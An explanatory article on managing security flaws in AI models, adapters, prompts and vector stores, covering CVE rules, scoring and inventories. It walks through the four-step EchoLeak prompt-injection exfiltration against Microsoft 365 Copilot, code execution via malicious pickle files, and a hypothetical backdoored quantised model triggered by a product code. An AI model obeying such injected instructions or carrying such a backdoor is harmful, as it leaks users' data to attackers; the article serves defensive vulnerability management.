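# Managing vulnerabilities in AI models, adapters, prompts and vector stores

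## How vulnerability management works and what AI adds to it

Vulnerability management is the process of finding out which known security flaws affect an organisation's technology, deciding what to do about each one, and checking that the remedy worked. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that lets someone read what they should not (violating confidentiality), change what they should not (integrity), or put the product out of action (availability). The process was developed for ordinary software, and since the late 1990s it has gained a public system of identifiers, databases, scores and inventories.

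Organisations now also run AI models, along with the adapters, prompts and document stores that shape what a model does. The old routine mostly works for the software around these components, but often not for the components themselves, because many of their flaws have no public identifier and many organisations have never listed the components they run. Following one ordinary flaw from start to finish is the easiest way to see what the routine depends on, which we need to know to judge how far it can be extended.

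### The cycle

An organisation first lists its assets. It then receives advisories, which are published notices that a product has a particular flaw, usually with the affected versions and the fix. An advisory feed is a regularly updated source of these notices, preferably machine-readable. The organisation matches the advisories against its list, ranks the matches by urgency, fixes the flaws it has decided to fix, and verifies the result. It then repeats the process, since new advisories arrive every day.

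The *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the same work into knowing, planning and executing. Knowing is demanding because it covers which software each asset runs "down to the level of packages and libraries", and most organisations never chose those libraries themselves. Planning means choosing a response. An organisation can accept the risk, mitigate it by patching or by putting a firewall in front of the vulnerable software, transfer part of it to an insurer or a service provider, or avoid it by removing the software. NIST points out that only a patch, update or upgrade eliminates the vulnerability and keeps the function. Executing includes checking that the patch has taken effect and that it stays in place, because someone may later restore an unpatched version from a backup.

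### One library flaw, from report to repair

Starlette is a small Python library for building web services. Few people install it deliberately, because it comes with FastAPI, a popular framework that uses it heavily. In *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*, nic-lovin describes reporting a flaw in Starlette in February 2026, at about the same time as the security firm X41 D-Sec did.

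Every web request carries a path, such as the address of an administration page, and a "Host" header naming the site. NVD's *CVE-2026-48710* explains that before version 1.0.1, Starlette rebuilt a request's full address from the Host header without checking that the header was well formed, but routed the request using the raw path. An attacker could therefore put a misleading path in the header. A security check that relied on the rebuilt address would then treat the request as one for a harmless page and allow it, while the router delivered the protected page.

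The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) scheme gives the flaw a shared identifier, CVE-2026-48710. "CVE" can mean either the scheme or a single identifier. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign identifiers, each within a stated scope, and many are suppliers covering their own products. The code-hosting company GitHub supplied the record for Starlette. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a record to identify at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to at least one public reference.

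OSV's *PYSEC-2026-161* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source packages, lists the same flaw's CVE, GitHub identifier and X41 D-Sec number alongside its own Python identifier. Without these aliases, a team could open four tickets for one flaw. The entry dates from 22 May 2026, and the CVE record reached the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) on 26 May, so a team that followed only the NVD would have learned of the flaw four days later.

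The NVD republishes CVE records and adds severity scores and standard product names, though since April 2026 only for those it ranks as priorities. Tools use the standard names to match products to vulnerability records. A Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) name is a string of fields. Red Hat's `cpe:/a:redhat:ai_inference_server:3.3::el9` indicates an application, then gives the vendor, product, version and edition. A Package-URL (purl) instead identifies a package by where it comes from, so `pkg:pypi/starlette@0.46.1` is version 0.46.1 of "starlette" in Python's public index. CPE matching depends on sources naming the same vendor, and they differ on Starlette. X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* gives the vendor as "Starlette". *CVE-2026-54282* (2026), an entry from the Luxembourg response centre CIRCL for a later flaw in the same library, gives it as "Kludex", the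 account that hosts the code. A tool that requires an exact vendor match will miss one or the other. Starlette's purl avoids this problem because it has no vendor field.

How bad was it? The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a set of answers about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. In the answers that OSV's *GHSA-86qp-5c8j-p5mr* (2026) reproduces, the attacker works over the network, with little difficulty, no account and no help from a user, and causes a limited loss of confidentiality and integrity but none of availability. Version 3.1 of the system gives each answer a weight:

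- impact: 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0)] ≈ 2.51
- ease of attack: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The sum is just over 6.40, which the system rounds up to the next tenth, giving 6.5, or "Medium". X41 D-Sec used version 4.0 of CVSS and got 7, or "High". The newer version separates harm to the flawed component from harm to the systems behind it, and the firm rated the harm to Starlette as none and the harm to whatever relies on it as high. Both scores seem defensible, because a library holds no confidential data of its own and the damage depends on what somebody has built with it.

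A score also doesn't show whether attackers are exploiting a vulnerability. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive to federal agencies, explains that the NVD lists every publicly known vulnerability that has a CVE, while the KEV catalog lists those with known exploitation. According to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026), the Starlette flaw entered the catalog on 2 September 2026, with a deadline of 16 September for federal systems. A team that had given the flaw low priority in May because it was rated "Medium" then had good reason to raise that priority.

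An organisation also has to know whether its software contains the flawed library. It can check a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which security agencies from more than a dozen countries co-wrote, asks for each component's producer, name, version, identifiers and cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The list should include the components of components, so Starlette would appear under FastAPI. It should also be complete enough that if a component is not listed, the reader can conclude that a new flaw in it does not affect them. That is a demanding standard, and it becomes important once some of the assets are not code.

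A match in the SBOM does not prove that a product is vulnerable, as Debian's *DSA-6302-1* shows. Debian, a Linux distribution, added the fix to the older Starlette releases it already shipped instead of moving its users to 1.0.1. As a result, version 0.26.1-1 is vulnerable and 0.26.1-1+deb12u1 is not, but a scanner that flags everything below 1.0.1 flags both. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is meant for such cases. A VEX file states, normally on the supplier's behalf, whether a particular vulnerability affects a particular product. Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710* lists Red Hat's VEX file for this flaw among its references.

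Red Hat's entries in the NVD record show how such statements can settle what nobody could work out from Starlette's own version numbers. Versions 2.6 and 2.7 of Red Hat's automation platform are affected, while the general entry for version 2 is not. The container images (packaged, ready-to-run copies) of its AI Inference Server are also affected. They include vLLM, a program for running language models. For the image built for Nvidia chips, Red Hat gives the safe point as build 1782352847.

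The repair is routine. The team upgrades, restarts the service so that the old code leaves memory, and confirms the version in the running process. It may also send a malformed header to check that the fix works. But anyone who had upgraded promptly in May and ran the service on Windows had to upgrade again within weeks. On 17 June the NVD received a record of another Starlette flaw, NVD's *CVE-2026-48818* (2026), which affected version 1.0.1 on Windows and required version 1.1.0. The flaw in CIRCL's entry required version 1.3.0.

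### What the cycle takes for granted

The Starlette case went fairly smoothly because four things held.

The product had a name, and everyone agreed which library it meant, though they disagreed about the vendor. Its versions were numbered, so "from 0.8.3 up to but not including 1.0.1" identified a definite set of copies. The same malformed header produced the same wrong address every time, so one test before the upgrade and one after it were enough to show whether the upgrade had fixed the defect. A supplier issued a patch, which others could install or, like Debian, adapt.

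None of these assumptions is quite safe even for ordinary software. Suppliers stop supporting products, and a patch may arrive months after the announcement or never, as NIST warns. The CVE Program has CNAs assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists, so the last assumption applies more to repairing a vulnerability than to naming it. Such failures are exceptions in ordinary software, and the cycle has workarounds for them, but they are closer to normal with AI assets.

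### What the AI assets are

An AI asset is a model, adapter, prompt or vector store that a system depends on. Each is stored as a file or a database record, or accessed through an account with a third party.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, often billions of them, stored in files of many gigabytes. The publisher of an open-weight model lets others download these files. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how the larger base model behaves. In low-rank adaptation, a common method, training leaves a large table of weights *W* unchanged and produces two thin tables, *B* and *A*, whose product *B* × *A* is added to *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is sixteen columns wide and *A* is sixteen rows high, the adapter holds 131,072, less than one per cent as many. An adapter therefore takes few resources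 to make and is easy to share, but it does nothing without its base model.

A quantised copy is a model with its numbers rounded to save memory, for instance from 16 bits each to 4, which cuts the file to roughly a quarter of its size. It answers much like the original, but its file has a different hash. Only the model's lineage, the record of which models, adapters and data it came from, connects the two.

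The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an application gives a model before any user input. It is plain text and may be in a source file, a configuration screen or a database row. A vector store holds texts as vectors, which are lists of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. When a question arrives, the application turns it into a vector too, fetches the nearest passages and adds them to the model's input. Anyone who can write to the store can therefore add text to that input. If the added text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions, the attack is called prompt injection.

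A hosted model runs on its provider's machines. The customer calls it over a network, using a name the provider chose, and never receives the model's files.

Ordinary software surrounds all these. The loader reads a model file into memory and runs it, and the serving software takes in requests and sends back answers. Attackers already target this software. CISA listed LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to various models, on the same day as Starlette. eSecurity Planet reports that a made-up access token was enough to open an authenticated session in LiteLLM, possibly with access to the tools connected behind it. LiteLLM has a name, numbered versions and a release that fixes the flaw, 1.84.0, so the cycle works for it as it does for any other program.

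An SBOM may not cover much beyond that software. CISA and its partners count AI as software and want the minimum elements applied to it, but they let an SBOM leave out files that are not code, and they define the hash for executable components. A folder of weights is arguably neither code nor an executable component. They acknowledge that AI systems may need more fields, but their document adds none.

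### Model files that run code and model files that hold numbers

Whether weights count as code depends partly on the file format. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving almost any object to disk, was for years the usual way to save models made with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for a small interpreter. Most of them put values on a stack, but some make the interpreter import a function by name and call it with arguments from the same file. Legitimate files need this because rebuilding a complicated object often means calling the function that constructs it. A malicious file can name a function that runs operating-system commands. The command then runs during loading, before the model is used, with all the permissions of the program that opened the file.

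Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has by default refused all functions outside an approved set. This helps a good deal, but it depends on attackers not finding a way around the restriction and on users not switching it off when an old file fails to load.

The safetensors format is designed so that a model file contains no instructions for the loader to execute. The first eight bytes give the length of a text header, which lists each block of numbers by name, with its type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers. To run code through the file, an attacker would have to find a bug in the loader, which would be an ordinary software vulnerability.

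Safetensors does not stop someone from training a model to misbehave on a certain phrase and saving its weights in that format. A download may also include Python scripts next to the safetensors files, and a loader allowed to run those scripts can execute malicious code, just as loading a pickle file can.

### A support assistant

The example from here on is an invented system, an assistant that answers customers' questions for a company that sells household appliances. Its base is an open-weight model that the company downloaded as safetensors. The company trained one of its two adapters on past replies from its support staff and downloaded the other, for German, as a pickle file from a public model-sharing site. When the main server is busy, a smaller one runs a 4-bit quantised copy of the base that a volunteer made and published on the same site. A system prompt sets out the tone and the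 rules on refunds. A vector store holds 40,000 documents, including manuals, policy pages and old support tickets, and staff add to it daily. Hard questions go to a hosted model. The serving stack is in Python and uses vLLM and FastAPI, which is built on Starlette.

When the Starlette advisory came out, this company could have followed the cycle exactly as described. The table shows where the same cycle would be hard to apply to the rest of the assistant.

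| Asset | Assumptions it breaks | How |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Reproducible defect; supplier's patch | The model usually picks its words partly at random, so an attack may work once and then fail. Publishers tend to release a new model instead of repairing the old one. |
| In-house adapter | Named product; supplier's patch | The name means nothing outside the company, which would have to retrain the adapter itself. |
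| German adapter | Numbered versions; supplier's patch | Its author may replace the file under the same name, and owes nobody a fix. |
| Quantised copy | Named product; supplier's patch | It carries the volunteer's name for it, and a repair to the original does not reach it. |
| System prompt | Named product; numbered versions; supplier's patch | It is a text that staff edit, and no outside supplier stands behind it. |
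| Vector store | Numbered versions; reproducible defect | The contents change daily, and a harmful passage matters only when a question brings it up. |
| Hosted model | Numbered versions; reproducible defect | The provider can change the model behind an unchanged name, so yesterday's test may not hold today. |
| Loader and serving software | None | These are ordinary packages with ordinary advisories. |

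The company could fix some of these breaks by changing its own practices. It could number the versions of its system prompt and pin the German adapter to one exact file by recording its hash. It has no similar fix for the randomness of the base model's answers or for changes on the hosted provider's side. The in-house adapter and the prompt also fall outside the public scheme because the CVE Program advises against assigning identifiers to products that were never publicly available. Whether a published model should get one is disputed.

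## Which AI flaws get a CVE and which do not

The CVE Program has no separate test for AI. Its current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, mention AI once, in a provision that forbids a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) from deciding whether to assign an identifier solely by the type of technology. A CNA therefore has to ask the same questions about a chatbot as about a web framework such as Starlette. The answers vary a good deal with the kind of attack and with which product the reporter blames.

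### The test

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Much of the difficulty in applying this definition to AI comes from the second part, because nearly every developer has a policy on what its model should refuse to do, and people disagree about whether that is a security policy.

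Several narrower rules settle most AI cases:

- Behaviour with no security impact should not count. An attacker gaining access is an impact, and so is a system going down.
- Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not count either, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.
- General-purpose malicious code never counts, but a product that someone has modified to become malicious may.
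- Each flaw that a supplier could fix on its own gets one identifier, and products that share the vulnerable code share the identifier.
- A CNA that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign one.

Most of these are recommendations or options, so two CNAs can reach opposite conclusions about the same report and both comply. Even a clear vulnerability gets an identifier only if somebody has disclosed it publicly or is likely to, so a flaw that a provider fixes on its own servers without telling anyone leaves no CVE record.

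### From malicious files to stolen models

Code execution on loading is the easiest case, though people often blame the wrong product. A pickle file built to run an attacker's code is malicious code, which the rules exclude. Any vulnerability is in the loader, and whether the loader has one depends on what its makers promised. Pickle's documentation warns of the danger, and a CNA may decide that a well-documented, widely known default is not a vulnerability. PyTorch's restricted mode, however, is meant to prevent such code from running. When a researcher found a way around it, the flaw was assigned CVE-2025-32434 and fixed in a new version.

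Whether a prompt injection qualifies for a CVE depends on what the attacker gains. According to Keller's *No CVE, no problem*, a blog post from the security vendor Zafran, an early conclusion of the CVE Program's AI Working Group is that injections that only evade a detector generally do not qualify, while those that produce a classic security weakness, such as exposing personal data, can. This account is second-hand, but it fits the rule on imperfect defences. For example, a planted passage that makes the appliance company's assistant rude does not harm anyone's security, but one that makes it send one customer another customer's tickets breaches confidentiality.

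Some injection flaws now go through the same cycle as library flaws. In October 2026 the code-hosting company GitLab (2026) published CVE-2026-96893, which concerns how its product handles input that ends up in a language model's prompt. According to the record, users should upgrade to version 19.2.8, 19.3.5 or 19.4.2. A team that runs GitLab can check its inventory against those versions without knowing anything about language models.

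A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. It usually fails the CVE test for two reasons. Refusal training is clearly an inherently imperfect defence, and output such as an offensive poem or a recipe does not compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability in the technical sense. However, a CNA could reasonably assign a CVE ID to a specific implementation flaw, such as a safety filter that reads only the first 4,000 characters of a message.

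Data extraction is harder to classify. An attacker who queries a model often enough may work out whether a given record was in its training data, or get it to reproduce passages it has memorised. If the data were private, this is a real loss of confidentiality, but all large models memorise to some degree, so a weakness in one product is difficult to identify. The case for an identifier is stronger when particular secrets can be extracted from a particular model, for instance because its publisher forgot to remove customers' addresses from the training set. The appliance company's own adapter, trained on staff replies, could leak data in this way, but it would get no CVE because the company never released it.

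At least one CVE, CVE-2019-20634, covers model theft by querying. Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed. Researchers collected the scores, trained a copy of the classifier on them, and used the copy to learn which wording got messages through. The record identifies the email product, and the supplier could fix the flaw by no longer revealing the scores. A CNA would struggle to name the weakness when a rival trains an imitation on a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot is meant to provide those answers.

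Poisoned and backdoored weights are the one class of flaw where the weights themselves seem a plausible subject for a CVE. Poisoned weights come from training data that an attacker has tampered with, and backdoored weights make a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. A CNA may treat a backdoored copy of a legitimate model as a vulnerability because it looks like a maliciously modified product.

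### EchoLeak, a flaw in a hosted service

Hosted services can have CVEs too, and EchoLeak is the best-known AI example. Researchers at Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an organisation's own emails and documents. Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for it in June 2025. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The email contains instructions for the assistant, worded as if for the human reader, and Microsoft's injection filter lets them through.
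2. Later the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, because it looks relevant.
3. The instructions make Copilot write the most sensitive material it has retrieved into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser fetches the image automatically, by way of a Microsoft service that the page trusts, and the address carries the data to the attacker.

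The employee does not have to click on anything.

The first step alone would probably fail the CVE test, since it only fools a detector that nobody expects to be perfect. The fourth step makes the whole attack a vulnerability, because internal data reaches an outsider. Under the rules, interdependent conditions count as one vulnerability. The attack needed every flaw it used, including those in the link filter and the route through a trusted service, so they count as one, although one could argue that Microsoft had several separate flaws to fix. Microsoft assigned one identifier, which names Copilot as the product and does not name the language model inside it.

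Customers have no version number to compare against this identifier and nothing to install, because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. The CVE Program has a tag, "exclusively-hosted-service", for records in which every known affected product is a hosted service, so a team can keep these records out of its patching queue. Customers can still learn from the record that outsiders could have obtained their data before the fix, and which supplier to question.

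Such records were fairly new. At an October 2024 workshop for CNAs, the presenters summed up the technology-neutral rules as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" (CVE Program, 2024). That December, the Program's governing Board discussed identifiers that Microsoft and Google had assigned to cloud flaws needing no action from users (CVE Program, 2024). Such records depend heavily on the supplier's willingness to assign them. Keller cites seven issues in ChatGPT that might leak personal data as examples of flaws that typically get no CVE, because they concern system behaviour and not a discrete defect. That reasoning seems to apply equally to EchoLeak.

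### Weakness classes CWE-1426 and CWE-1427

A CVE identifies one flaw in particular products. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues the types of mistake behind such flaws, and a CVE record should cite the type that applies. The CWE entries on generative AI include CWE-1426 and CWE-1427.

CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. GitLab's CVE belongs to this class. CWE-1426 applies when a product uses AI-generated output without validating it properly. Robust Intelligence (2024), an AI security company, reports that this entry appeared in the July 2024 release of the catalogue. The same release marked an older entry, on recognition systems that handle manipulated inputs badly, as AI-related, and added an AI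 example to the entry on command injection. EchoLeak arguably involves both mistakes, since an email entered the prompt as though it were an instruction and an image address in the model's output went unchecked.

CWE-1427 is a "base" entry, which is normally meant to be detailed enough to suggest specific methods of detection and prevention. Yet according to its description, there is "often no way for the model to differentiate" malicious prompt language from the rest. A developer can therefore introduce this weakness while following the best available practice. The CWE number is useful for searching a CVE feed for injection flaws or labelling internal findings consistently, but a team cannot use it to determine whether one of its own systems is affected.

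Both entries place the mistake in "the product" that calls the model. NVIDIA wants CVEs to do the same.

### NVIDIA's argument against numbering models

NVIDIA, which publishes both AI models and the software that serves them, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that most proposed model CVEs describe something other than a model vulnerability. Some describe flaws in the software around the model, such as insecure session handling. Others describe supply-chain tampering, which NVIDIA would leave to supply-chain controls. The rest describe statistical behaviour common to all models, such as memorisation and susceptibility to hostile inputs.

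The company compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents bit by bit through carefully built queries. The database works as designed throughout, and the flaw belongs to the application that passed the queries on. NVIDIA would have a CNA ask two questions before numbering a model:

1. Did the model fail to do the job it was trained for, and did that failure breach security?
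2. Does the problem belong to this one model, so that an identifier would help its users find and fix it?

It expects the answer to both to be no in almost all cases.

The first question is less useful than it seems, because only the second explains why NVIDIA makes an exception for deliberately backdoored weights, which it calls a "discrete, trackable artifact" that may warrant a CVE. NVIDIA says that a jailbroken model "applies its parameters as trained" and counts this as normal operation. But a backdoored model also applies its parameters exactly as somebody trained them, so by that reasoning no model could ever fail.

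An identifier is useful when it separates affected systems from unaffected ones. If every model can leak some of its training data, a CVE for that flaw in one model gives that model's users no new information and may lead everyone else to think they are safe.

NVIDIA's position is also stricter than the CVE Program's rules, which do not require a flaw to be unique to one product. If there is no secure way to use a shared specification, a CNA must assign a single identifier covering everything built on it. NVIDIA describes CVEs as tracking "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but the Program also assigns them to flaws that have no fix. NVIDIA's position is better read as a proposed change to the rules.

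The comparison with SQL is also imperfect. A developer can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Nobody has an equally reliable separation for language models, a limitation noted in CWE-1427. The application's developer can limit the damage by restricting what the model can read and do, and by checking its output. That is still a reason to assign most prompt-injection CVEs to the application, where those decisions are made, but the model contributes more to the flaw than the database does in SQL injection.

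### The case for numbering model flaws, or for a separate scheme

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) used a thought experiment to explore what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVEs. By mid-April 2024, the CVE Board had held a workshop to sort examples of AI "vulnerabilities" under the then-proposed rules. Participants concluded that nothing prevented CNAs from assigning identifiers to vulnerabilities in large language models (CVE Program, 2024). Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* favours building new AI vulnerability standards into the CVE Program, arguing that security teams already trust it.

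Others see a more fundamental problem than eligibility. Researchers and suppliers usually follow coordinated disclosure, which keeps a flaw secret until a patch is ready. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report on an expert workshop, describes a long discussion of what happens to this process when no patch is possible. Several participants also felt that AI flaws attract unusual attention, which gives organisations a reason not to disclose them or even look for them.

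*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) therefore proposes an Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Database (AIVD) with its own reporting format. It also calls for new severity scores and a new list of weaknesses, because the existing ones miss much of what goes wrong in AI. The position paper *Mind the Gap* similarly argues that disclosure processes built for ordinary software do not suit AI security. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which cites both works, offers a taxonomy of AI security incidents. The taxonomy is for describing attacks that have happened, and would complement a register of flaws rather than replace it.

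The most developed alternative is *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), from people around the AI Village, a community that runs public AI-hacking events at the DEF CON security conference. It drops the requirement that a flaw be a security vulnerability, so biased output could qualify as readily as leaked data. Publishers would extend the model card, the document that accompanies a model, to state what the model is for and what it should not do. A reporter would show that the model departs from this statement, an automated check would confirm the finding, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

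This solves a problem that the CVE test leaves open. A "security policy" is hard to enforce if nobody has written it down, and publishers would write it down in the model card. But a publisher who promised little in its own card would have few flaws to answer for. The proposal tries to limit this by letting the scope expand as reports come in.

### One backdoored model under both approaches

Suppose that before making the 4-bit copy on the appliance company's smaller server, the volunteer trained the model to print every document it has just fetched, including old support tickets, whenever a message contains a certain product code. The copy otherwise behaves like the original. A researcher discovers the trigger and publishes it.

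The answer to NVIDIA's second question is clearly yes, because this file has the backdoor, the original does not, and users know what to do about it. Under the CVE rules, the copy is a modified product that has become malicious, so a CNA may assign an identifier. The volunteer is not a CNA, so the researcher would ask one that covers research findings, or a CNA of last resort, which handles what no other CNA covers. The record could list the volunteer's account as the supplier, give the upload date in place of a version, and include advice to delete the file. If the company has recorded where its copy came from, it can match the copy to the CVE record and act the same day.

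NVIDIA adds that supply-chain integrity controls often deal with backdoors better than a CVE does, but they would not help much here. A signature or hash check would catch a file that a stranger swapped after publication. This file would pass because it is the one the volunteer published. A company that refused all copies from unknown people would have been safe, but one already running the file needs a public notice.

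The CVE record works less well for models derived from the backdoored copy. If another user trains that copy further and publishes the result under a new name, the backdoor may have survived, or it may now work one time in five. Products that share vulnerable code share an identifier, but the rules don't specify whether weights altered by further training are still the same code. A CNA that is unsure should assign a new identifier, so one act of sabotage could lead to dozens of them. A flaw report with an automated test attached would be more useful to the owners of the derived models, because each could run the test. A CVE record can link to such a report, so for this flaw a better report format would help much more than a second numbering scheme.

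Suppose instead that nobody has tampered with anything, and the original base model prints its fetched documents in three out of ten attempts when asked in a roundabout way. NVIDIA would blame the assistant, with some justice, for giving the model access to old tickets. But the assistant is private software, or at most one company's website, so a CVE identifier for it would not warn the other organisations that use the same base model. The report could be useful to them and to the model's publisher, but the CVE process has no obvious place for it. Cases like this are the best argument for a separate process for model flaws.

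### The AI Working Group's draft playbook

CNAs must decide such cases with little official guidance. The CVE AI Working Group, which grew out of the Board's 2024 exercise, regarded flaws in AI tools as straightforward but listed three harder questions in the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for August. It asked whether poor-quality output is a vulnerability, whether applying a product trained on medical conditions to business is one, and how a record should give versions for a hosted service that changes daily.

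The current rules partly answer these. Bad output with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, which largely answers the first two. On the third, a CVE record may identify a product by dates as well as by version numbers, so "the service as it ran before 1 June" is acceptable, though this helps a customer only if the provider gives the dates.

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that by January 2025 the group was drafting a document on the Program's stance. In April the CVE Program (2025) planned to review a first draft of an "AI Playbook", along with a proposal to tag AI-related records. A few months later, the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) still listed the first draft as forthcoming. Meanwhile, the group had compiled a sample of existing AI-related CVEs to share with the maintainers of CWE and CVSS.

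The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October 2025 describe a draft guide for organisations that release AI-enabled products, concentrating on unsafe model loading and prompt injection. The group stressed that most, but not all, issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. Board members asked for a more precise distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, and had not decided whether to publish a white paper or a blog post. They also liked a proposal for case studies on the CVE website.

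As of early December 2026, the Program does not appear to have published the playbook, which still seems to be a draft rather than policy. An organisation that wants to know whether a flaw qualifies for a CVE has to rely on the general rules and past records.

### What the counts measure

Counts of AI flaws with CVEs vary by source. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined about 128,000 CVEs disclosed from 2021 to 2025. It sorted them into three groups using a system of several AI agents, in which one proposed a label and another criticised it. About 1.57 per cent, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these, 1.05 per cent of the total, were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, such as flaws in the software that AI systems run on. Only about 670, or 0.52 per cent of the total, involved attacks on AI itself. The system then mapped these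 attacks to a NIST taxonomy of adversarial attacks, and some categories had very few records.

Because AI records make up a small share of the total, even a low error rate could distort the result. If the system wrongly labelled one in 200 of the other 126,000 records as adversarial, it would produce 630 false entries, nearly as many as it found in total. CVE descriptions are also often too brief to show whether an AI component was involved. Maugeri recommends giving the system full advisories and using more advanced models.

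The security company Trend Micro counts at least 2,100 AI-related CVEs for 2025 alone, more than Maugeri found in almost five years. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports an average of 132 new CVEs a day in 2025, or about 48,000 in the year, so Trend Micro classes over 4 per cent of them as AI-related. The different periods explain some of the gap, because Maugeri presented the study in October 2025, before the end of a busy year, and the earlier years had fewer AI products to find flaws in. But Trend Micro's figure would still be higher if all of Maugeri's records dated from 2025, so most of the gap probably comes from what each counted as AI-related. Analysts could reasonably disagree about the Starlette flaw, for example, because it affects a great deal of AI serving software but its description concerns web addresses.

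Neither figure measures the flaws that never got an identifier. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keyword matching and a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions on GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of them, or at most 312, had a CVE. Many discussions may concern the same flaw, or only a question about settings, so this percentage does not show what share of AI flaws have a CVE. Still, a team that watches only CVE feeds will miss nearly all of these discussions.

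### When the supplier says no

Many AI flaws never get a CVE because the vendor has no channel for reporting them or does not accept that they are flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 64 per cent had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI flaws. A researcher who finds a way to extract training data cannot tell, when the policy does not mention AI flaws, whether the vendor will treat the finding as a security report or as a complaint about the product.

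The supplier's opinion counts for a lot in the CVE process, but it is not final. A supplier that is a CNA gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier. If it decides that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree, but the rules have no such provision for when it decides that none exists. If the flaw is public and the supplier declines to assign an identifier or stays silent for 72 hours, a Root (an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs) must decide for itself whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the Root decides that it is, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw is not yet public and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the reporter has to open a dispute.

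A reporter can get a CVE even if the supplier initially disagrees that the issue is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for January describe one such case, involving an unnamed supplier. A second CNA sided with the researcher, took the matter to the Root and eventually published the record itself. It is unclear from the minutes whether the product involved AI. According to the minutes, the 72 hours often cited for assigning a CVE should start only when someone determines that a vulnerability exists, not when the issue is first reported. That determination is the hard part for AI flaws, so researchers could wait a long time, and some may publish a blog post instead.

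The CVE Program's 2026 *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which brings AI companies into the Program as CNAs, will not do much about this. It covers vulnerabilities that the companies discover with their models, and they may not assign identifiers for the products of any supplier that is already a CNA. A change in the August 2026 rules may help more. Some suppliers accept reports only on terms that restrict what the researcher can disclose. If a CNA offers no way to request an identifier without such terms, it now loses its right of first refusal, and the researcher can ask another CNA.

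## Finding the AI assets that inventories miss

An advisory about a model, such as the notice about the backdoored quantised copy, helps only organisations that know they run that model. Models often go unlisted because most inventory tools are designed to find software packages, whereas weights, prompts and document stores usually reach a system by other routes.

### Why ordinary discovery misses them

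*TAIBOM* (2025) explains that SBOM tools find components by analysing compiled programs, reading package metadata and build files, or searching source code. This works well for libraries, because a Python project normally lists them in a file such as `requirements.txt`, from which the package manager installs them.

A model rarely appears in a project's package list. A line of code such as `from_pretrained("bert-base-multilingual-cased")` specifies the model, and the library downloads the weights the first time the line runs. The package list contains only the library, transformers, so it looks the same whichever of the roughly one million models on Hugging Face the program loads.

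*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 popular open-source projects that rely on pre-trained models for their main function, and found 1,059 uses of 381 different models. Only 21.2 per cent of the projects documented their models anywhere outside the code. More than half used several models, and in some of these the program could swap one model for another, so even a careful reader of the code may not know which one is running. The sample dates from February 2024 and contains only public code, so a company's private code may be better or worse documented.

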